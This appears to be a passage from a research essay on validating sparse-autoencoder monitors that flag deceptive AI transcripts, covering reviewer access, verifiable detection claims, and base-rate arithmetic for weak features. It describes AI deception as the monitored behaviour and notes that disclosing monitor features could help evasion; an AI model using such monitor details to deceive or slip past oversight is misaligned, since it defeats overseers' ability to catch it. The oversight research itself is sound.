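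Reviewers who have only a written report can't recompute a margin or rerun a reworded prompt. If the report says that no concerning features were active, they have to trust that the SAE would have detected a problem. METR expects future reviews to have different terms, and it would be useful for those terms to include access to encoder scores.

More access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Publishing a monitor's false alarm rate or a feature's sensitivity would hardly do that, although revealing which features the monitor uses could help someone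 evade it.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk about auditing AI companies until they make standardised claims that outsiders can verify. Cotra is writing about the general risk of losing control of AI, which there is no settled way to measure. Claims about monitors can be much narrower. For example, a developer could state that a monitor with a fixed threshold, running on a named version of the model, raised no alarms on 3,000 independent benign transcripts and caught 45 of 50 planted cases. An outside evaluator with access could repeat that test.

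Barez and colleagues propose a broader framework for evaluating interpretability claims, with five dimensions and a single protocol. A common format like this would make it easier to compare features with probes and natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic now uses more. Most of the six checks also apply to those methods, but reporting a distance from the feature threshold is specific to sparse features.

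### The case for keeping weak signals

Few features would pass all six checks, and discarding the others could throw away useful information. Suppose a feature is active on 60% of deceptive transcripts and 5% of ordinary ones. If one transcript in 10,000 is deceptive, then about one in 830 transcripts with the feature active is deceptive. Staff who read 1,000 transcripts that the feature flags would find an average of 1.2 deceptive ones, compared with 0.1 if they read 1,000 chosen at random. Anthropic's pipeline for Claude Mythos Preview found real episodes in a similar way.

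This is a good argument for using weak features to decide which transcripts to read. It doesn't support treating unflagged transcripts as safe, because the feature would miss 40% of the deceptive transcripts. The strict checks should therefore limit what a developer can claim based on a feature, but staff should still be free to use it to choose what to read.

Reviewers have limited time to read what weak monitors flag, so a feature should be used only if it catches cases that other monitors miss. Suppose a probe catches 80 of 100 planted cases. A feature that catches 60, including the 20 that the probe missed, could be well worth the extra false alarms. A feature that catches 75 of the same 80 cases as the probe would add only false alarms.
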